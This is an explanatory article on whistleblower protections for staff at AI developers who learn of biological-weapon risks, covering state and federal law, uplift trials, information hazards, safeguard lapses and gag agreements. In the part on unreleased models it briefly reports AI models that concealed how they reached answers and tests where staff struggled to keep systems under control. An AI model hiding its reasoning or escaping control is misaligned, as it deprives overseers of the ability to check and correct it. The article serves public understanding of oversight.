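# Whistleblower channels for disclosing catastrophic biological risks at AI developers

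## What is a whistleblower channel, and what makes biological reports different?

A whistleblower is someone who learns through their work of danger or wrongdoing and reports it to a person or body with the power to act. A whistleblower channel is the route the report takes. Some channels are internal, such as a manager or an anonymous reporting line, and others lead outside the organisation to a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislator. A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it.

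Companies that build the most capable AI models now test whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon. The staff who run the tests may conclude that a model is dangerous, or that their employer has hidden or played down the results. Two measures are aimed at people in that position. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, has not passed Congress. Both are meant to supplement older whistleblower law, which many employees of AI developers still have to rely on.

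### How whistleblower law works

A whistleblower statute has to specify who may report, what they may report, to whom they may report it, and what the employer may not do in response. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, similarly divides the subject into personal scope, material scope, channels and remedies.

California's general law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry but not contractors. LawAI regards this as a serious gap for AI, because developers often hire contractors to evaluate safety and to "red-team" models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. New York's equivalent, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, defines employees to include former employees and individual independent contractors, as set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*. The US Congress's *Whistleblower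 Protection Act of 1989* strengthened an existing ban on reprisals against federal workers. The amended text in govinfo's *Government Organization and Employees* (title 5 of the United States Code) covers employees of most federal agencies and people who apply for jobs there. It could therefore protect a government scientist who tests an AI model, but not a scientist who tests the same model for the company that built it.

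California and New York also differ in who may receive a report. According to FindLaw's text of section 1102.5, a California employee may report to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body that is holding an inquiry. The California Attorney General also runs a whistleblower hotline and must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. In New York, an employee may report to a supervisor or a "public body", which includes any member of Congress, any court and any police officer. Before going to a public body, however, the employee must make a good faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. This requirement has five exceptions, including an imminent and serious danger to the public, a reasonable belief that the supervisor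 would conceal the matter or destroy evidence, and a reasonable belief that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. Neither state's list includes journalists or the public, so an employee who publishes a warning online cannot rely on either provision.

The main rule for employers is that they may not retaliate by firing, suspending or demoting the person, or by threatening to. In New York, retaliation also includes steps that would damage a former employee's prospects elsewhere. Californian employers may not adopt a rule or policy that stops staff from making a protected report. But subdivision (g) of section 1102.5 exempts rules that protect trade secrets, as well as action against employees who breach them. An AI developer could well argue that its test methods and results are trade secrets, and an employee cannot tell from the statute's text alone how far that argument would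 succeed.

An employee who suffers retaliation in California can receive a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, and a court may also award attorney's fees. In New York, the employee has two years to sue, and either side can request a jury. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay and, for wilful or malicious violations, punitive damages. It can also make the employee pay the employer's legal costs if the case had no basis in law or fact.

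### Reports of illegality and reports of danger

For AI, the most important difference between whistleblower statutes is which reports they protect. Some protect only reports that someone has broken the law (an illegality standard). Others also protect reports that something is dangerous, even if it is legal.

New York has tried both, and a case from its nuclear industry shows why the difference matters. Frank Bordell, a health physicist for General Electric at the Knolls Atomic Power Company, told his superiors that as many as seven employees might have been exposed to enough radiation to require a report to the federal Department of Energy. Unsatisfied with their response, he went to the department himself. The company suspended him three weeks later and fired him eight days after that. Bordell sued, conceding that General Electric had not violated any rule but arguing that his reasonable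 belief was enough. In *Bordell v. Gen. Elec. Co* (1996), the New York Court of Appeals disagreed, holding that the statute of the time protected only reports of an actual violation that also endangered the public.

New York's legislature later rewrote the section. Since 26 January 2022, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *New York substantially expands employee whistleblower protection* (2022), an employee has needed only a reasonable belief either that the employer is breaking the law or that its conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger" to the public. FindLaw's July 2026 copy of the section has the same wording. Bordell, who had gone to his supervisors first, would have a much better case today.

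California's section 1102.5 covers an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, even if the employee turns out to be wrong. The section does not list lawful dangers as grounds for a report, and Counsel Stack's 2026 text of its first subdivision is the same on this point. A notice to staff at CSUDH, a campus of California State University, adds unsafe working conditions to the grounds, but this addition concerns the safety of employees. It would help a laboratory worker whose employer exposes her to a pathogen, but it does little for an employee who fears that a model will help a stranger harm the public.

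The federal statute protects reports of both kinds. It treats an employee's conclusion as reasonable if a disinterested observer, given the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion.

An employee might find that a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon, and her employer may have broken no law by training it. LawAI argues that novel AI risks often involve no clear violation, so a law that protects only reports of illegality leaves people unprotected at the stage when early intervention is possible. In New York, the danger alone would be enough to protect her report. In California, before SB 53, she would also have had to identify a rule the company had broken. SB 53 partly fills that gap for certain staff.

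The illegality standard still has the advantage that an employee, an employer and a judge can all compare the conduct with a written rule. Under a danger standard, someone has to estimate the danger, often before anything has gone wrong, and may have to defend the estimate in court. For biological risk from AI, the estimate usually rests on one kind of test.

### Biological evaluations and uplift

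A biological evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of how much the model could help with biological work that someone might use to cause harm. In the simplest form, testers ask the model questions with known answers and compare its score with that of human specialists. In another, specialists hold long conversations with the model and try to draw out dangerous assistance, sometimes with its safeguards switched off to see what it could do if someone bypassed them. The most demanding form is a controlled trial in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without.

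Such trials measure biological uplift, how much a model improves a person's ability to do harmful biological work compared with other sources. A model can produce a lot of information about biology and still provide almost no uplift if a library or search engine would have helped the person just as much. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk similarly excludes information that is already publicly available.

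Suppose 10 of 50 novices complete a task with only a search engine, and 20 of another 50 complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is 20 percentage points, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points to about 38, so the true effect could be trivial or alarming. Testers also cannot responsibly ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless stand-in tasks and must judge how well the results carry over to the real thing. A company and one of its own scientists can therefore honestly disagree about whether the same result shows a danger. To settle the matter, an outsider would want to see the tasks, the questions people asked the model, and its answers, as well as the score.

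### Information hazards, and three kinds of content

That material may itself be harmful. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this problem and defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm "or enable some agent to cause harm". Among the types he distinguishes, a data hazard comes from specific detail, such as a blueprint. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough because a competent person can work out the rest, and sometimes proof that something is possible will do. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that is already public, which shortens an adversary's search through the many ways of doing harm.

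Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) applied this definition to biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. They found no clear line between safe and dangerous knowledge, since much of it is useful for both medicine and misuse, and they treat hazard as a matter of degree. They consider information high-risk if it gives a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. This is close to the idea of uplift, applied to a document instead of a model. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which a piece matters less while many others are missing, and the pieces that are hardest to find matter most. The risk also depends on the audience, because a fact that is dangerous in the hands of a rogue state may be useless to a lone terrorist without equipment or skill.

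A warning about an AI model can contain three kinds of content, and the hazard of each is different:

- **That a danger exists.** The model gave novices substantial help with weapons-related work, and the company knew.
- **Where it lies.** The help came at a particular stage of the work or with a particular class of agent, or it got past a particular safeguard.
- **How to exploit it.** The questions that drew out the help, the model's answers, and the working steps in them.

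Details of how to exploit a vulnerability are mostly a data hazard in Bostrom's terms. Its location is closer to an idea or attention hazard, since it narrows the search without supplying the method. The mere fact that it exists is usually the least dangerous information, but Lewis and colleagues cite two historical cases in which concern alone gave an adversary ideas. The ban on biological weapons in the Geneva protocols suggested to Japan that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

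### The evidence that convinces may be the evidence that should not spread

Most whistleblowers can strengthen a report by adding evidence, as an accountant does by attaching the ledgers to a report of fraud. For a scientist reporting a dangerous model, that evidence can itself be dangerous. A one-line warning is safe to pass on, but the employer can dismiss it by replying that the trial was small or that the volunteers could have found everything online. Answering these objections would take records of what people asked and what the model told them, which are exploitation detail. The law also encourages fuller disclosure, because an employee who may one day have to prove reasonable cause has a strong reason to keep and hand over the most complete record.

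Biosecurity specialists face a similar difficulty. The 2024 article *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* addresses people who find a flaw in the tools that screen orders for synthetic genetic material. It warns that proving in practice that the flaw could lead to a biological threat, when a theoretical explanation would be enough, may worsen the information hazard. It recommends taking as few steps as possible toward an actual hazard.

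General whistleblower law partly addresses this problem, because the federal statute allows fewer recipients for more sensitive information. A federal employee may disclose ordinary wrongdoing to anyone, unless a law specifically forbids it. If the information is secret for reasons of national defence or foreign affairs, the employee is protected only if they take it to an official such as an agency's inspector general, or in some cases to Congress. The two state laws don't restrict recipients further for hazardous content, so the recipients are the same whether a report is a single sentence or a complete set of transcripts. A private company's test results will not normally be classified.

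People who favour strong channels argue that outsiders know too little about what happens inside the company. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early draft of the bill, argues that most government bodies lack the expertise to assess these models without inside information, and that whistleblowers are often the "last line of defense" when commercial incentives conflict with public welfare. Secrecy can also do harm. Lewis and colleagues describe scientists who in 2013 reported a new type of a known toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and who published without the genetic data for fear of misuse. This restricted who could work on a treatment and made a mistaken alarm harder to correct. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the original findings on both how different the toxin was and whether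 the antitoxins worked.

Those who fear the reports themselves reply that a leak cannot be undone, and that a public dispute over whether to release information draws attention to it. They can also cite the same paper, in which Lewis and colleagues consider it risky to publicise even things an expert would easily rediscover if the likely misusers are many and unskilled. Uplift trials are about such unskilled people. Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty about the degree of hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard is worse than overestimating it. But they also infer that information clarifying how large a hazard is has great value, and an insider's report on a biological evaluation may be such information.

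## What can people inside an AI developer know about biological risk that outsiders cannot?

An insider's report justifies its risks only if outsiders learn something from it that they could not have found themselves. Staff at an AI developer see the results of biological evaluations before the company decides what to publish. Some can use models without the safeguards that apply to customers, including models the company never releases. Some know how managers concluded that a model was below a danger threshold, and staff are often the first to learn that a safeguard has failed. Outsiders depend mainly on what the developer writes about itself, most importantly the system card (or model card), a report on a model's abilities and risks that developers usually publish at release. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every few months that covers its models together.

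### Test results and unreleased models

Developers differ greatly in how much they publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which covers seven companies, credited Anthropic with more than ten chemical and biological evaluations of Claude 4 Opus, with human and AI scores for comparison. It rated the detail on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderate and listed no such evaluations for DeepSeek's R1. An outsider cannot tell from an empty entry whether the company ran no tests or ran them and did not publish the results.

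Published scores can also be hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* calculated the share of each developer's biological testing that consisted of benchmarks, meaning fixed questions graded by a computer. It was around 40% at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Epoch considered benchmarks the only tests whose results outsiders could clearly interpret, because outsiders can usually look at example questions. More realistic tests, such as long sessions with experts, are not benchmarks, so a developer that tests more realistically may leave outsiders with less to check. An employee who sat in on such a session knows what the expert asked, which answers were wrong and whether the errors would have mattered.

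*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a framework for reporting chemical and biological benchmark evaluations. These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so outsiders could learn less from a typical report.

A model that never goes on sale may have no system card. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one such model, called Model 2, which is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 and has not put it through the full set of pre-release tests. Outsiders know the model exists because Anthropic chose to disclose it,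 and a competitor with a similar model might not have done so.

Some staff worry about unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for the news site Axios. IBTimes UK's summary of her article, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, describes models that concealed how they reached their answers and tests in which staff struggled to keep systems under control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The summary covers fears about control rather than biology, but the same secrecy would also hide a biological result from outsiders.

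### How a company decides that a model is below the threshold

Developers define capability thresholds and promise stronger precautions for models that cross them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls them critical capability levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers novel chemical and biological weapons. In each case, the company that built the model decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

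The decision is often quite uncertain. Anthropic described the stricter protections it activated for Claude Opus 4 as precautionary. It judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop biological weapons, but said this judgment was uncertain. It concluded that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel weapon.

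*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside analysis of the Mythos 5.1 decision, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 on the public evidence, but the reviewers had concerns about that evidence. Most of it came from experts, possibly fewer than ten, who worked with the model and judged its help. Only three assessed its help with chemical weapons. In one automated design task, Anthropic gave the model a budget of a million tokens (the units of text a model processes), worth about $50. The people in the comparison group had two or three hours each, at research scientists' pay. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model can do. Anthropic's staff could check this by rerunning the task with a larger budget, and may already have done so.

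A developer can also change its threshold. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to apply to AI that can "significantly help" threat actors, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic also wrote that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold, so a reader could reasonably suspect that they would have met the old one.

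In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi (2026) accepts the substitution of expertise as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. He expects that if a leading developer's model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects these companies to act on an obvious danger even if the threshold's wording doesn't cover it. The people who drafted the change know whether they wrote it before or after the test results came in, which greatly affects how much trust the new threshold deserves.

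Anthropic also estimates the chance of a catastrophe with a novel weapon. According to Zvi, it puts the chance that a given well-resourced actor tries to make one at 1% to 10%, the chance that the attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that a finished weapon is released within a decade, mostly through deliberate use, at 5% to 20%. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single actor. Zvi quotes an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would follow if there were about ten such actors.

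Zvi finds several of the inputs too low and asks how many actors there are. The question is fair because the inputs are guesses, and doubling all three multiplies the result by eight. Outsiders cannot tell from a published range who proposed the numbers or whether the company's own biologists disagreed.

Anthropic staff did disagree about another part of the same report. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check the draft for omissions. The model's review, which Anthropic published, described the decision to raise the rating for misalignment (the risk that models act against their developers' intentions) as "genuinely contested inside the company". The review also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents. A company's own model is hardly an independent auditor, but the review gives some idea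 of what internal access adds, since readers of the rating alone would have seen only the word "low".

### Safeguards that failed

Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, these filters did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

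Anthropic later searched this traffic with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on one model having flagged the right transcripts, and outsiders can't repeat the search because they don't have the traffic. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other gaps it didn't know about.

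Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider these platforms, and the company has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. The gap closed in April, and the public learned of it in mid-August. For about four months, some staff knew about a hole in the biological safeguards that readers of the February report could not have known about. An employee who wanted to warn the authorities during that period would have needed to say only that the filters were off on a particular platform, without disclosing any biology.

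In April 2026, an outside tip revealed another failure, which Anthropic's monitoring had missed. A few contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of those models, Mythos Preview, was exposed without the blocking filters for roughly two weeks. The route had been open for several weeks when Anthropic learned of the problem, and the company contained it within 90 minutes.

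Developers also hold most of the evidence about attempted misuse. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that the company had blocked multiple accounts whose activity could have supported weapons development. Judging how serious those attempts were requires conversations that Anthropic holds. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) defines "uplift" as how much more harm someone causes with AI than without, judged by speed, scale and depth. An outsider cannot convert that measure into the completion rates of a biological trial.

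### What outside bodies have confirmed

Outside bodies have done more to confirm weaknesses than reassurances. The UK government's AI Security Institute looks for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Zvi reads the August report as saying that the institute is much better at finding new ones than Anthropic's other methods are. This is independent evidence about the safeguards, but it does not settle how dangerous the model would be without them.

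The outside reviewers point out that Anthropic gave third parties a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for risks such as autonomy, but reported no independent assessment of its chemical and biological risks. They would like an assessor to see all the non-public data, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They cite as an example a report by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on a recent Anthropic risk report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but did not do so for the August one.

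An example from outside biology suggests that access to non-public material could change a reviewer's conclusion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received such material from Anthropic for METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that the risk from models automating research was very low, but METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion. This does not show that the biological sections are equally weak, but it is a reason not to assume that a company's argument is sound just because it is long.

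Google's outside testing is difficult to assess because, according to a comment on an article by Zvi about Gemini 3, Google does not name the institutions that tested the model, so outsiders cannot ask them about their work. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The addition was about alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, but the caution applies equally to a biological test in which nothing alarming happened.

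### The trial by Hong and colleagues

The best public evidence on biological uplift comes from outside the developers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the laboratory work of producing a virus. One group of 76 used the internet alone, and the other 77 also used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, and nobody taught either group the laboratory work.

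Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference is well within chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the AI group's success rate was about 1.4 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

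This result does not prove that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the main comparison runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's rate. Since that rate was 6.6%, the interval for the model group runs from under 2% to about 17%.

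The trial is an even weaker guide to current models, because participants spent most of their time with the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation. GPT-5 became available two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. In the task that required the most design work, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Checking whether newer models still do this is an obvious step for a developer.

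The results also depend on how well the participants used AI. They had four hours of training in it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. People now have more practice, and specialised tools have appeared since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case or what models can do with additional tools.

Other limits could instead lead readers to overestimate the risk. Participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so even a high completion rate would not have meant that they could make a weapon.

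Anthropic now treats several of its models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. The trial neither supports nor refutes that judgement, because it tested earlier models. No comparable public trial of 2026 models appears to exist. If a developer has run one privately, its staff know the results, and the public does not know the trial took place.

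### Three earlier insiders

Insiders have revealed biological secrets before. Vladimir Pasechnik directed an institute in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of Soviet laboratories. In October 1989 he defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He knew that the network was a cover for a biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty the Soviet Union had joined, and that it was far larger than Western governments had thought. They had been suspicious since a 1979 outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat, but they did not know what was happening inside the institutes.

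Nobody could confirm Pasechnik's account quickly. British and American officials questioned him, their governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 a joint team visited several of the sites. Their hosts kept them out of some areas and gave explanations that the visitors did not believe. Stronger confirmation came in 1992, when Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States and described the programme from a more senior position. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the same year. Pasechnik's information was decisive, but others could rely on it only with the help of a second insider and two governments that had the power to demand access. He also took it to officials who could keep the technical detail secret.

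Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, the Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball", was also an insider, in that he had worked at the site he described. After arriving in Germany in 1999, he told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed about a hundred reports to the United States but would not let the CIA question him. One American official who had met him had doubts. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, nevertheless presented the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council as fact. UN inspectors visited the site that month and found that its layout did not fit his story. The invasion went ahead in March. Investigators later found no such laboratories, and in 2011 al-Janabi admitted that he had made them up.

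Much of the account's appeal was that it was detailed and came from someone with the right background. The officials who relied on it could not question him, and some of those who could check parts of it found problems that did not reach the decision-makers or did not change their minds. A false report about an AI model should be easier to catch, because the company will have logs of the test and someone can rerun the test. But this helps only if someone outside the company can obtain the logs, since officials would otherwise have to choose between the employee's word and the company's.

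Becky McClain's situation was the closest to that of staff at an AI company. She was a molecular biologist at Pfizer's laboratories in Groton, Connecticut. She complained about unsafe practices and believed that a colleague's work with an engineered virus had made her ill. Pfizer dismissed her in 2005. By her account, the company refused to give her full details of the virus, saying they were trade secrets. In April 2010 a federal jury found that Pfizer had retaliated against her and awarded her $1.37 million.

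McClain knew what had happened in the laboratory, but Pfizer had the records that could show what the virus was. The jury decided whether the company had punished her for speaking up, not whether the virus had made her ill. The verdict in her favor came about five years after she lost her job and did little to establish how dangerous the laboratory was. An AI scientist who won a retaliation case over a biological evaluation could likewise be compensated for the dismissal without any finding about the model.

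### Disclosures about biology at AI developers

As of late November 2026, no insider appears to have publicly disclosed evidence about biological risk at an AI developer. Anthropic itself disclosed the failures described above, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have had fewer failures, or they may not have looked as hard. Staff may have warned someone in private, or non-disclosure agreements may have kept them quiet.

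Two former safety staff have issued public warnings without disclosing inside information about biological risk. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, before he resigned in the autumn of 2026. In an essay discussed in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argues that AI companies are not nearly careful enough, and that fixing this will take changes to their culture as well as rules and laws. He was better placed than almost anyone to know what the published reports left out, but his argument is general. Alex Turner, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind until June, did discuss biology. In an interview reported in Sky News Arabia's *باحث سابق في غوغل يحذر من خطر جائحة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, he warned that AI systems with broad powers might one day use laboratories to develop a pathogen that causes a pandemic. An outsider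 could have made this forecast, and it contains no evidence about any Google model.

The most relevant case may be OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers whom it accused of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers* recounts the case from *Wall Street Journal* reporting. OpenAI called the alleged disclosure a mishandling of sensitive information, while Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said the dismissals looked like the firing of whistleblowers. OpenAI identified neither the information nor the organisation, so outsiders cannot tell which description is fairer or whether the information concerned biology.

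## What has kept AI company staff from reporting, and what do company channels offer?

The staff who know most about a developer's biological risks have had good reasons to keep quiet, including the terms of their contracts, how AI companies pay and dismiss people, and how easily a colleague could guess who wrote an anonymous report. Developers say they have internal channels for safety concerns, but only OpenAI appears to have published its full policy.

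### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI developers pay staff partly in equity, which becomes the employee's own ("vests") in stages, and people who leave normally keep what has vested. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that the non-disparagement agreement would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticising the company, even over facts that were already public. A scientist who had tested OpenAI's models for biological risk and who signed could not have criticised the company's published safety reports after leaving.

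Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the provisions. The paper credits the media coverage for this retreat, since the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. It is not a neutral source, because Koch leads the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for stronger protection, but OpenAI did retreat within weeks and without a court order. The public knows about Kokotajlo because he refused to sign, since anyone who signed had promised not to talk.

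A second dispute followed in July 2024, when whistleblowers sent a letter complaining about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which draws on a *Washington Post* report, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements could have led to penalties for workers who raised concerns with federal regulators, and that the agreements required staff to give up their federal right to whistleblower compensation. The SEC pays rewards for information that leads to successful enforcement, so this waiver would have removed a reason to report.

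Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says the agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before going to regulators. For whistleblowing, this was the more serious allegation, because it concerned reports to the government as well as public criticism. OpenAI replied that its policy was never meant to bar such disclosures. Even if that is true, an employee reading an ambiguous clause without a lawyer might well have assumed they needed permission.

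The problem may have extended beyond one company. In a June 2025 statement, Senator Chuck Grassley's office said restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements at some AI companies discourage staff from disclosing information to the federal government. Grassley, who introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the Senate, said AI whistleblowers had come to him, but he did not name their employers.

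### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

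The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" calls on AI companies to make four commitments. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish critics by withholding vested pay. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would let staff voice concerns openly, including to the public, as long as staff protected trade secrets. And they would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

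The last demand goes furthest. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. But in practice the employee would often decide whether the other processes had failed. The signatories made an exception for trade secrets but not for information that is dangerous in itself. The two overlap only partly, since disclosing most trade secrets would not harm the public, and a hazardous fact about biology may not belong to any company.

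According to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked AI companies in 2025 to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company, which the article does not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

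Former staff were still objecting to non-disparagement clauses in late 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from Google DeepMind over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries, and told the BBC in October that her contract barred her from criticising Google for life. Andreas Kirsch, who had also resigned, published the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. He said it had no exemption for protected disclosures, and that he had raised this formally in September without result.

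IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that some current staff in Britain then found the same clause in their own contracts. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has since removed the post-employment restriction for new hires but has not changed existing contracts. Staff with older contracts therefore rely on an assurance that Google could later withdraw.

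British law already limits such clauses. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that seeks to stop a protected disclosure, and protected disclosures can cover dangers to health and safety. A scientist in London could therefore probably report a dangerous biological result through a route the Act recognises, despite the clause. One employee noted that an unenforceable clause can still intimidate. Someone deciding whether to report would have to know about section 43J and trust it.

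### Equity, visas and small teams

An employee with no restrictive contract still has a lot to lose. Transformer points to future payouts and to at-will employment, the usual arrangement in the United States, under which an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. Dismissal normally ends the vesting of equity. Staff of a private company often need its permission to sell the shares they already own. OpenAI's 2024 promise removed one threat, but its employees' financial dependence on the company largely remained.

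Losing a job can also threaten a worker's immigration status. Many skilled foreign workers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which tie them to a sponsoring employer. If the job ends, they generally have at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. A retaliation claim takes far longer. Becky McClain, the Pfizer scientist, waited about five years for her verdict, and a foreign employee in her position might have had to follow the case from abroad.

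Whistleblowers' long-term careers can also suffer. AIWI followed six people who raised concerns and eventually put their names to them. Three founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, one still works for the company concerned, and another was legally vindicated but cannot find work. These six were chosen because they became known, so their cases cannot show how common each outcome is. Prospective whistleblowers are still likely to look at them.

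Anonymity helps less in a small team. A reporting system can hide an employee's name and network address, but the report's contents may reveal who wrote it. The expert sessions on Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, may have involved fewer than ten experts in all. A complaint that quoted one session would narrow the list of suspects to the people who attended it or read its transcript. Leaving out such details protects the author and the public but weakens the report. OpenAI warns staff that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

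### Dismissals with disputed causes

Staff also watch what happens to colleagues who object. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026. She had opposed its plan for an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT and, according to Sayidali and colleagues, had raised child-safety concerns within weeks of losing her job. OpenAI said that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*, that the decision had nothing to do with any issue she raised. She denies discriminating against anyone, Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*.

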